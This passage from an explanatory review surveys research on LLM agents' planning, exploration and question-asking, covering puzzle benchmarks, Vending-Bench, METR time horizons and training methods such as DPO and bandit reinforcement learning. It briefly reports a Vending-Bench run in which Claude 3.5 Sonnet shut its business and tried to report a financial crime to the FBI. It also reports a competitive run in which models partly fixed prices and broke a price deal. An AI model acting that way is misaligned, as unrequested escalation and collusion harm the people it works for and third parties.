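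*Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that PlanBench can't test whether an agent notices a failed action and adjusts, because it uses a fixed set of problems and doesn't execute the plans.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step, including Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length.

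Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved puzzles well up to a certain puzzle size, beyond which their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size they also began to reason less, although they had room to continue. Even when the prompt contained the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same size. The researchers took this as a sign that reasoning models have basic limits in carrying out exact computation.

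Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen later said it started as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its points mattered.

The first concerned output limits. A 15-disk solution takes 32,767 moves, far more than fit into the 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) that the models could write. Some models stopped partway, writing that the full list would be too long. Models could write a short program that prints the moves when Lawsen asked for one.

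The token limit doesn't explain the whole collapse. At roughly ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves), but accuracy was already near zero at about ten. The accumulation of small errors may explain more. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right will finish eight disks (255 moves) 77% of the time and ten disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time. At 99%, those figures fall to 8% and practically zero. Whole solutions could therefore collapse suddenly even if the error rate per move stayed low and constant, so the collapse doesn't necessarily mean that the model becomes unable to follow the method at some size.

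Lawsen also points out, correctly, that Apple's researchers included unsolvable cases of the river-crossing puzzle and counted them as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. There is no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) then reran both puzzles. The models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at around eight disks, even when they could produce the solution in stages. So the river-crossing failure, one of the most striking that Apple reported, came from the test itself, but the Tower of Hanoi failure was a real limitation of models at the time.

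A few months later, Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle in more than a million moves without an error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. In each call, the model received the strategy and the current position and proposed one move, and the program repeated the call until one move led by three votes. If a single call is right 99.9% of the time and there is only one wrong move to choose, the wrong move wins the vote about once in a billion steps. This assumes that errors are independent, and voting can't fix a step that the model usually gets wrong. Because the researchers supplied the strategy, the experiment is evidence about carrying out a plan rather than finding one.

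### Preferring the worse move

An agent that makes a bad move may have misjudged the alternatives, or judged them correctly but not acted on that judgment. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tried to tell these two causes apart by looking inside the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B.

The experiments used two environments. In Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map and sees only the four neighbouring cells, though its prompt includes a record of what it has seen. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent has 15 steps to find and buy a product that matches a description, and earns a reward between 0 and 1.

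The models often looped, alternating between the same two actions. Qwen2.5-7B did this in 81% of its attempts and reached the goal on 13% of the maps. The larger Qwen looped in 42% of its attempts and reached the goal on 58% of the maps.

The researchers used probes to find out what the models had computed. A probe multiplies each number inside a model at some layer by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They fitted the weights to predict the value of each possible action. In Grid, an action's value depended on how many steps to the goal would remain after it on the map seen so far, with unseen cells counted as free. In WebShop, they let the model continue the task 40 times after each choice of product and averaged the rewards.

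They then compared the action that the probe ranked highest with the one the model preferred.

| | Model wrong, probe right | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34–58% of decisions | 0.1–1.8% |
| WebShop | 40–44% | 8–13% |

In Grid, when a model preferred a worse move, the probe identified the right one more than 95% of the time. In WebShop, the models chose the better of two products only about half the time, while the probe was right in over 80% of cases. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation.

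A probe can mislead because it is trained on correct answers and may combine information that the model itself never combines. The probe in Grid also worked where the agent had to take a detour around an obstacle, so it wasn't just measuring the distance to the goal. This makes it more likely that the models had computed something about the route, but it doesn't show that they used it to choose their moves.

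The researchers therefore tried changing the internal numbers. Pushing them in the direction that the probe reads had little effect on which action the model chose. They had more success with a method that first learns how a model's numbers shift when the values of its options really differ, then adds that shift during play. This worked best in the later layers. When they used the probe to select the action to favour, success in Grid rose from 14% to 30% for the small Qwen, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS and from 59% to 68% for the large Qwen. Average reward in WebShop rose for all three models, most for the large Qwen (from 0.36 to 0.45).

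The two smaller gains in Grid were six and nine extra maps out of 100. The controller also replaced moves into walls with the best legal move, which may have contributed to the gains. Still, changing the models' internal numbers did affect their choices, and the results fit a pattern from Collaborative Battleship, where Llama 4 Scout collected useful answers but fired at the wrong squares. None of the three models is close to the strongest of late 2026, so whether stronger models have the same gap is an open question. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI don't offer for their commercial models.

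### Long games and a simulated business

The Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* tests models on 25 text adventures that Infocom released in the 1980s. A game can take a person more than 30 hours and hundreds of exact commands. The model has no outside tools, so it has to keep track of the map, remember what it is carrying and solve the puzzles from the transcript.

When the benchmark came out in summer 2025, the best models got a little over a third of the way through the games on average, and about twice as far when the prompt included the official hint booklets. Models typically failed because of memory lapses. They acted as if they had picked up an object that was still lying somewhere else, or walked in circles. In *Wishbringer*, most couldn't get back down a cliff they had just climbed, although they only had to reverse the directions in their own transcript. These scores are more than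 a year old, from when GPT-5 was among the strongest models. Newer models probably get much further, given how fast scores rose on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026.

Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can keep a business running over a long period. The agent runs a simulated vending machine: it finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the first version, which Backlund and Petersson published in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most money on average, but some of its runs failed. In one, it assumed that deliveries had arrived before they had, couldn't restock and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. No single step was difficult, but the agent started with a wrong date and never went back to check it. Such failures had no clear connection to when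 the model's memory filled up.

The second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Every agent starts with $500. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. GPT-5.1 did worse, partly because it trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before it had the details of the order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

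Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000. That figure is for a skilled player rather than an average person. A human volunteer on the first version ended with $844, well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average of about $2,200. According to Andon Labs, models have become better at staying coherent for a whole year but lack the analysis needed to find the best suppliers and prices.

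The newest figures come from a competitive version in which three models ran rival vending machines on one street and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude's balance isn't comparable with the solo scores because the models had rivals nearby and partly fixed prices with each other.

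### Time horizons

The results on software tasks look very different. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports a time horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

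To calculate a horizon, METR runs a model several times on each of many tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 27 hours and β = 1, a model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 7 hours and 99% of tasks that take 16 minutes, so the 50% horizon is a poor planning guide for a user who needs near-certainty. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them.

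METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, although people often take it to mean how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand solvers could each take one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

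Length is only part of what makes a task hard. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, was tested on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them and failed every attempt at another third. If long tasks were chains of independent steps, each equally likely to fail, success rates on tasks of similar length would be much closer together. Many failures must come from particular obstacles that the model can't get past, however often it tries.

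Long horizons are also hard to measure precisely. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon in March 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only guesses of how long humans would take. In May, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the November update added longer ones.

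ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the older data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the human times were handled. The horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's human times are all off by as much as individual testers differ from each other, every horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR also averages only people's successful attempts, and counting the failed ones would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

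### Work without a clear check

METR's tasks are self-contained, with precise instructions and a program that checks whether the result is right, so an agent can often run the tests itself, see that something broke and fix it. This kind of recovery raised the figure from 37% to 90% in the earlier example. In a job without tests, the agent may make no more errors than before, but it notices fewer of them, and later steps build on the ones it misses.

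Checkable tasks are also easier to train on. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, so it needs a way to decide what to reward. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures of AI capabilities, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

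METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths varied greatly, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all paid work. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole instead of relying only on automatic tests.

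METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving here too. The staff rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

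Companies have started to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at tasks that its employees gave to agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run OpenAI's models. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain these results, since code is easier to test than most things. A large existing code base that takes unwritten knowledge to work on may be as much of an obstacle as a missing test.

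Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from these data that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. By Naam's reconstruction, the METR trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

The direction is plausible, but the ratios probably exaggerate the gap. The 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, and when Naam matched the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing password or an unclear request. The model from the formula above succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours. If 15% of its tasks were impossible at any length, its 80% horizon would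 fall to 1.7 hours, and if 19% were impossible, it would fall to 20 minutes, even though the model's ability to sustain a long task had not changed.

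## Training models to ask and explore

Many of the methods described so far put a program around an unchanged model, as BED-LLM does in Twenty Questions. Developers can also train the model itself, by showing it good decisions or rewarding good results. A model that has learned to ask and explore needs no extra program, and it might handle tasks for which nobody has written one.

### What the training reward covers

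A language model first learns to predict text, and most text doesn't record someone choosing actions and finding out what happens. Developers then train it to give replies that people prefer. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* that most methods for this second stage deal with a single reply to a single message.

Scoring each response on its own gives a model little reason to ask clarifying questions. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, one with a probability of 70%. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing the likelier meaning scores 0.7 on average and asking scores 0. If the score instead covers the whole conversation and an extra turn subtracts 0.1, asking and then answering correctly scores 0.9. If raters reward questions for their own sake, the model might ask even when it needs no more information.

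Scoring the whole conversation creates a different problem, known as credit assignment. If an agent wins a game of Twenty Questions after 12 questions, three of them useless, a single reward at the end reinforces all 12. Useful questions appear more often in games that end well, so training does come to favor them, but only over many games. Exploration is even harder to reward, because trying a neglected option usually lowers the immediate reward, and any benefit tends to come much later.

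### Scoring each question

*Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, by Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), avoids the credit problem by scoring each question separately. Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small open model from 2023, played both asker and answerer and also labelled the candidates. Given eight candidates from two categories, such as four birds and four weapons, it wrote questions until one split the remaining candidates exactly in half. That question, which has an expected information gain (EIG) of 1 bit, became the preferred question in a training pair, and one with an EIG below 0.8 bits became the rejected question. The model produced 55,000 such pairs without human labels.

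The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), calculates a margin for each pair:

margin = β × [log(π(better) ÷ π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) ÷ π₀(worse))]

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives to a question, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Training increases the margin, which makes the better question more likely relative to the worse one.

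| Candidates shown | Games won: before, after | Questions per won game: before, after | Average EIG: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, familiar categories | 56.7%, 68.9% | 7.1, 5.2 | 0.34, 0.45 |
| 8 things, new categories | 51.1%, 61.1% | 7.5, 5.2 | 0.29, 0.40 |
| 8 celebrities | 71.1%, 72.2% | 7.6, 5.1 | 0.35, 0.47 |
| 16, familiar categories | 44.4%, 51.1% | 9.5, 6.3 | 0.31, 0.38 |
| 29, mixed | 17.2%, 31.0% | 8.8, 8.1 | 0.31, 0.28 |

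The trained model was better but still weak. With eight candidates, a program that names them in random order always wins, needs 4.5 questions on average, and never asks a question expected to yield less than 0.54 bits of information until only one candidate is left. The large gain with 29 candidates may also be smaller than it seems, because it is a rise from five wins to nine in 29 games.

After a "no", the original model's next question tended to be uninformative, while the trained model concentrated on the remaining category. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce games of good questions, also shortened the games, but it lowered success on the three sets of eight to between 42% and 47%. Seeing worse questions next to better ones may have helped the trained model, though the two methods also used different amounts of data.

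*Learning to Ask Informative Questions* shows that the gains from training can extend to new categories and longer lists. All of its tests were games of Twenty Questions with a visible list of candidates, so they don't measure whether the model would ask a user better questions.

### Learning from whole games

For most tasks nobody can calculate the EIG of a question. PAPRIKA, the method that Tajwar and colleagues developed, needs only a score at the end. They built ten groups of tasks:

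- Twenty Questions and a game about guessing a city
- Wordle and Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden word or code
- Battleship and Minesweeper
- a murder mystery and a customer service problem
- a puzzle about the rule behind a changing row of cells
- a bandit in which the agent tries options 20 times and then names the best.

Llama 3.1 8B played each training task at least 20 times, at a high temperature so that the attempts differed. For each task, the researchers paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen one that had failed or taken much longer. The model first learned to imitate the better attempts and then trained on the pairs with a version of DPO for whole games. Training used about 22,500 examples in all.

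In that version, a game's margin is the sum of the margins of the agent's turns, so the method reinforces every question in the better game, good or bad. It relies on the number and variety of games to cancel out the mistakes.

Average success across the ten groups rose by 47% relative to the original model. To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on nine groups and tested it on the tenth. Success on the bandit rose from 42.25% to 62.25%, although the model had seen no bandits in training. The model also improved on the other held-out groups they highlight, but its gain on Mastermind was minimal.

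These held-out games weren't all equally new to the models. A model trained without Twenty Questions has still practised guessing cities by asking questions. The Mastermind result is more surprising, because the training set included Wordle, the most similar game, and that hardly helped. When Pedrozo and colleagues tested a PAPRIKA model on their own city game with the list hidden, it won slightly fewer games than the original Llama. Tajwar and colleagues warn that training may not transfer to some tasks, and may even worsen performance on them, but they expect transfer to improve as the number of training games grows.

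The model's scores on standard exams barely changed. It had gained its new skills without losing old ones, but there was no evidence of a wider benefit.

Two other projects report gains on games outside the training set. *Playpen* (2025) trained models on dialogue games and found that reinforcement learning generalised better than imitation or preference training. *Player-1* (2026) used sixteen artificial video games, chosen because many games share demands such as aiming and steady movement. Transfer of those skills has little to do with deciding what information to seek.

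### Copying a bandit algorithm

A model can learn by copying a good algorithm where one exists. Nie, Su and colleagues (*EVOLvE*, 2024) recorded the choices of UCB, the bandit rule that adds a bonus for rarely tried options. They then trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, to predict UCB's next choice from the history so far.

They compared this with helping an untrained model by having a program calculate each option's estimated reward and exploration bonus and put both numbers in the prompt. The model only had to add them and pick the option with the highest total. The tests were 16 ordinary bandits and two film recommendation tasks, in which the best choice depends on the user. The table shows how often each method earned significantly more than the other methods and models in the study. Ties don't count as wins.

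| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ordinary bandits | Film recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, full history | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Untrained, with UCB's numbers | 32.2% | 46.4% |
| Trained, full history | 65.6% | 28.6% |
| Trained, with processed history | 28.3% | 89.3% |
| UCB itself | 90.6% | 96.4% |

Training helped far more than giving the model UCB's numbers did on ordinary bandits, but it helped less on film recommendations, probably because the calculation there is too complicated for a model to learn from examples of choices. Training on histories that included the numbers gave by far the best result on film recommendations, but on ordinary bandits it lost most of the benefit of training.

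The untrained model made poor use of the help. In one set of bandits, even when given both numbers, it chose the best option only 16.8% of the time over 1,000 rounds, compared with 65.0% for UCB.

Training on easy bandits with five options also raised the win rate on hard ones with 20, from 34.0% to 48.4%. The hard bandits were still a version of the same problem. Similarly, the film tests used new users, but the kind of users and films stayed the same.

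### Rewarding results instead

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, first looked at why Google's open Gemma 2 models explore so little. Given ten buttons and 50 rounds, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of the buttons and the 27-billion-parameter model tried 65%. The small model mostly copied whichever action appeared most often in its history, regardless of its reward. The large one rarely did this, but it stuck to the best button it had found so far.

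The large model also often failed to act on its own calculations. When asked to work out UCB's totals before choosing, it identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. Luo and colleagues later found a similar gap inside models that preferred the worse of two moves.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning. The 2B model wrote out its reasoning, pressed a button and received the reward, and training strengthened the reasoning and choices that had led to high rewards. The share of buttons it tried fell at first, then rose to 12 percentage points above its level before training. Adding 1 point to the reward whenever the model pressed a new button raised the share further, from about 50% to 70%. Without written reasoning, the trained model barely matched an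 untrained model that used it.

Schmied and colleagues also trained the small model on noughts and crosses, where its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. They trained it separately for this game, so the result doesn't show that practice with buttons helps with board games.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, compared different rewards for the same task. A bandit's own payouts are a noisy guide, since a good option can pay badly by chance. During training, though, a program knows each option's true average μ and can reward the quality of a choice instead of its luck:

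reward = (μ of the chosen option − lowest μ) ÷ (highest μ − lowest μ)

A third reward was 1 if the model chose the option UCB would have chosen and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 50-round games with five options and tested it on 64 games of 300 rounds. The last column shows the share of games in which an agent never chose the best option again after round 150.

| Agent | Average reward | Best option chosen | Best option abandoned |
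|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Rewarded with payouts | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Rewarded for quality of choice | 1.01 | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for agreeing with UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| Taught to write out UCB's arithmetic | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

All four kinds of training brought the model close to UCB on average, and the skill lasted for games six times as long as those in training. But the trained models sometimes gave up on the best option for good, which the untrained one never did. The numbers are small (9.4% is six games and UCB's 4.7% is three), but the model's reasoning supports the finding. After training to agree with UCB, it nearly always wrote down a slightly different formula:

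- UCB's bonus: C × √(ln t ÷ n)
- the model's bonus: C × √(ln(n + 1) ÷ n)

Here *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is how often the agent has tried the option. With C = 0.5, UCB's bonus for an option tried twice grows from 0.70 in round 50 to 0.84 in round 300, so UCB will eventually try it again. The model's bonus for the same option stays at 0.37 however many rounds pass.

Chen and colleagues explain this by how UCB behaves over a game. Late in a game, UCB usually picks whatever looks best, so the training data contain many examples of exploitation and few of exploration. A model can therefore earn most of the reward for agreeing with UCB by picking whatever looks best.

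This result can be reconciled with that of Schmied and colleagues, whose training made a model explore more, because the two models started with opposite faults. Gemma 2B hardly explored at all, while the untrained Qwen chose the option with the best average only 65% of the time and lost rewards by switching too often. Training seems to have pushed both towards whatever earned the most in games of 50 rounds, which is different from teaching them to explore when a task is longer or riskier.

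Transfer can be fragile even within bandits. The model that learned UCB's arithmetic was trained only on rewards of 0 and 1. When given negative rewards, it got simple sums wrong and then often ignored the results of its calculations. The model trained by reward to agree with UCB handled the same change much better.

### Teachers who know too much

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) retested models from Qiu and colleagues. They report that Qiu and colleagues found a better way to train an assistant than showing it the right answer each time. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights to a user. The flights differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and the assistant doesn't know how much the user cares about each. After every round, it sees which flight the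 user preferred.

Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B on the user's actual choices and another on the recommendations of a program that follows Bayes' rule. These recommendations are sometimes wrong because the program, like the model, has to estimate the user's preferences.

Suppose the evidence so far gives flight 1 a 60% chance of being the user's favourite, but the user then picks flight 2. Training on the user's actual choice teaches the model to recommend flight 2, even though the evidence favoured flight 1, which is what the program recommends. These mismatches would average out with endless data, but with limited data they make it harder for the model to learn how recommendations should depend on the evidence.

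In the retest, the copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, and the other copy did so 69% of the time. The untrained model's agreement was close to the one-third expected by chance. This measure favours the first copy because it was trained to match the program, so the researchers also examined the models' internal activity. The first copy's activity matched the correct beliefs about the user more closely. Transplanting those beliefs into the second copy improved its recommendations, but not to the level of the first, so the second was also worse at turning a belief into a choice.

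Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the order of the evidence and added random choices, but all their test sets used the flight task, in which the assistant never decides what to find out. This kind of training can teach a model to use evidence, but not to choose which questions to ask.

A teacher with too much information can also harm that choice. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, November 2026), a review of training for information seeking, describes models that learned to search from a teacher that already had the evidence. These models tended to stop searching too early, presumably because the teacher had never needed to search for long.

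In May 2026, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian also used a teacher that had more information than the student. For each version of a task, a program calculated the best decisions from that version's true probabilities, such as how often an action succeeds, while the model had to infer those probabilities from examples. Their main task is to manage a store of energy. Charging it carries a small penalty, and working earns a larger reward when the store is full. They trained a model on the best sequences of actions for up to 3,200 versions of the task. Before starting each new version, the model received two examples of optimal play.

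| Steps | Random choices | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 15.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 31.1% | 15% |
| 15 | 46.4% | 43.2% | 15% |

The figures are the share of the best possible reward that each lost. The untrained model was hardly better than chance at 15 steps, and training removed about two-thirds of its loss. Training also helped when actions failed more often than in any training task, or when energy readings were either more or less reliable.

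But the trained model depended on its two examples. When the examples contained random play instead of optimal play, its loss over five steps rose from 3% to about 20%. In a second task, where it had to reach a hidden goal on a grid, it earned about 95% of the best possible reward for goals it hadn't trained on. However, it didn't have to search for the goal, because it could learn the location from examples that an agent wouldn't have in a truly new problem.

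### Training on the agent's own questions

Another approach is to teach an agent how its environment works before teaching it what to do. Usually this means predicting what it will see after each action. Much of what it sees is irrelevant to its decisions, though, and the fact it needs may appear nowhere in the next observation. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, let the agent's own questions determine what it studies:

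1. At each step of a recorded task, the agent writes down three things it believes about the environment and three open questions that could affect its next action.
2. A program searches records of other attempts for evidence on all six.
3. A larger model uses the evidence to write a short text that corrects mistaken beliefs and answers what it can.
4. The agent trains on these texts, then on a few successful attempts, and finally by reinforcement learning.

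Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate in a simulated household rose to 83.1%, compared with 76.8% after training on next observations and 74.0% with neither. In the online shop WebShop, the figures were 73.4%, 67.2% and 59.4%. A 7B model gained less. In a version without reinforcement learning, leaving out the agent's beliefs and questions cut household success from 24.7% to 18.0%.

The questions are used only to build the training material, and the finished agent isn't necessarily any better at asking or testing. Three other models judged about 80% of the texts factually supported, and people who checked a small sample put the figure at 70%, so some of what the agent studies is wrong. All the tests used environments that had also supplied training data, so it is unknown whether the training helps in new ones.

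### Searching for information

Search is the most useful setting in which developers now train models to ask questions. Each query is a question, and the model has to decide when to send one and when it knows enough. Huang, Lu and colleagues describe several ways to address the credit problem. CoBRA runs the same task with and without a search tool and rewards the model for searching when that makes a difference, so the reward is close to the value of information. Other methods estimate how much closer each query brought the model to the correct answer.

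These refinements may matter less than expected. In a controlled comparison by Zhao and colleagues, cited in the review, a simple reward for the final answer remained competitive with more elaborate schemes. The coverage of the searchable documents also substantially affected the results.

The review reports transfer to new budgets, to other base models and, in one case, from a closed collection of documents to the open web. It reports weaker transfer between search engines. Along with what it needs to know, a model can learn which wording works best with one search engine, and those habits help less with another.

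### Training or a program around the model

Conventional algorithms are hard to beat on bandit problems. UCB, which takes one line of arithmetic, did better than every trained model in *EVOLvE*. Schmied and colleagues also tried forcing models to press each button once before choosing freely. This rule brought the untrained 27B model almost level with UCB and helped more than any other aid they tested. The model could choose well once it had the information, but it didn't explore enough on its own to get it.

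In question games, too, programs have produced larger gains than training aimed at asking. DPO raised success by 1 to 14 percentage points, while BED-LLM more than doubled GPT-4o's success at guessing animals and CaptainQA's Bayesian aids more than doubled Llama 4 Scout's score in Battleship. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differed. Programs also make every turn slower, and writing one requires knowing the task's structure. No equivalent of UCB exists for murder mysteries or customer service, and training across many games has the most to offer on tasks like these.

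The choice may matter less for newer models. BED-LLM gave no consistent advantage to the 2026 reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested, apparently because general reasoning training had already given them much of what the program provides. Most models in this section's training experiments were small, and none was a frontier model of late 2026, so it is unclear how much the strongest models would gain from special training in asking and exploring.
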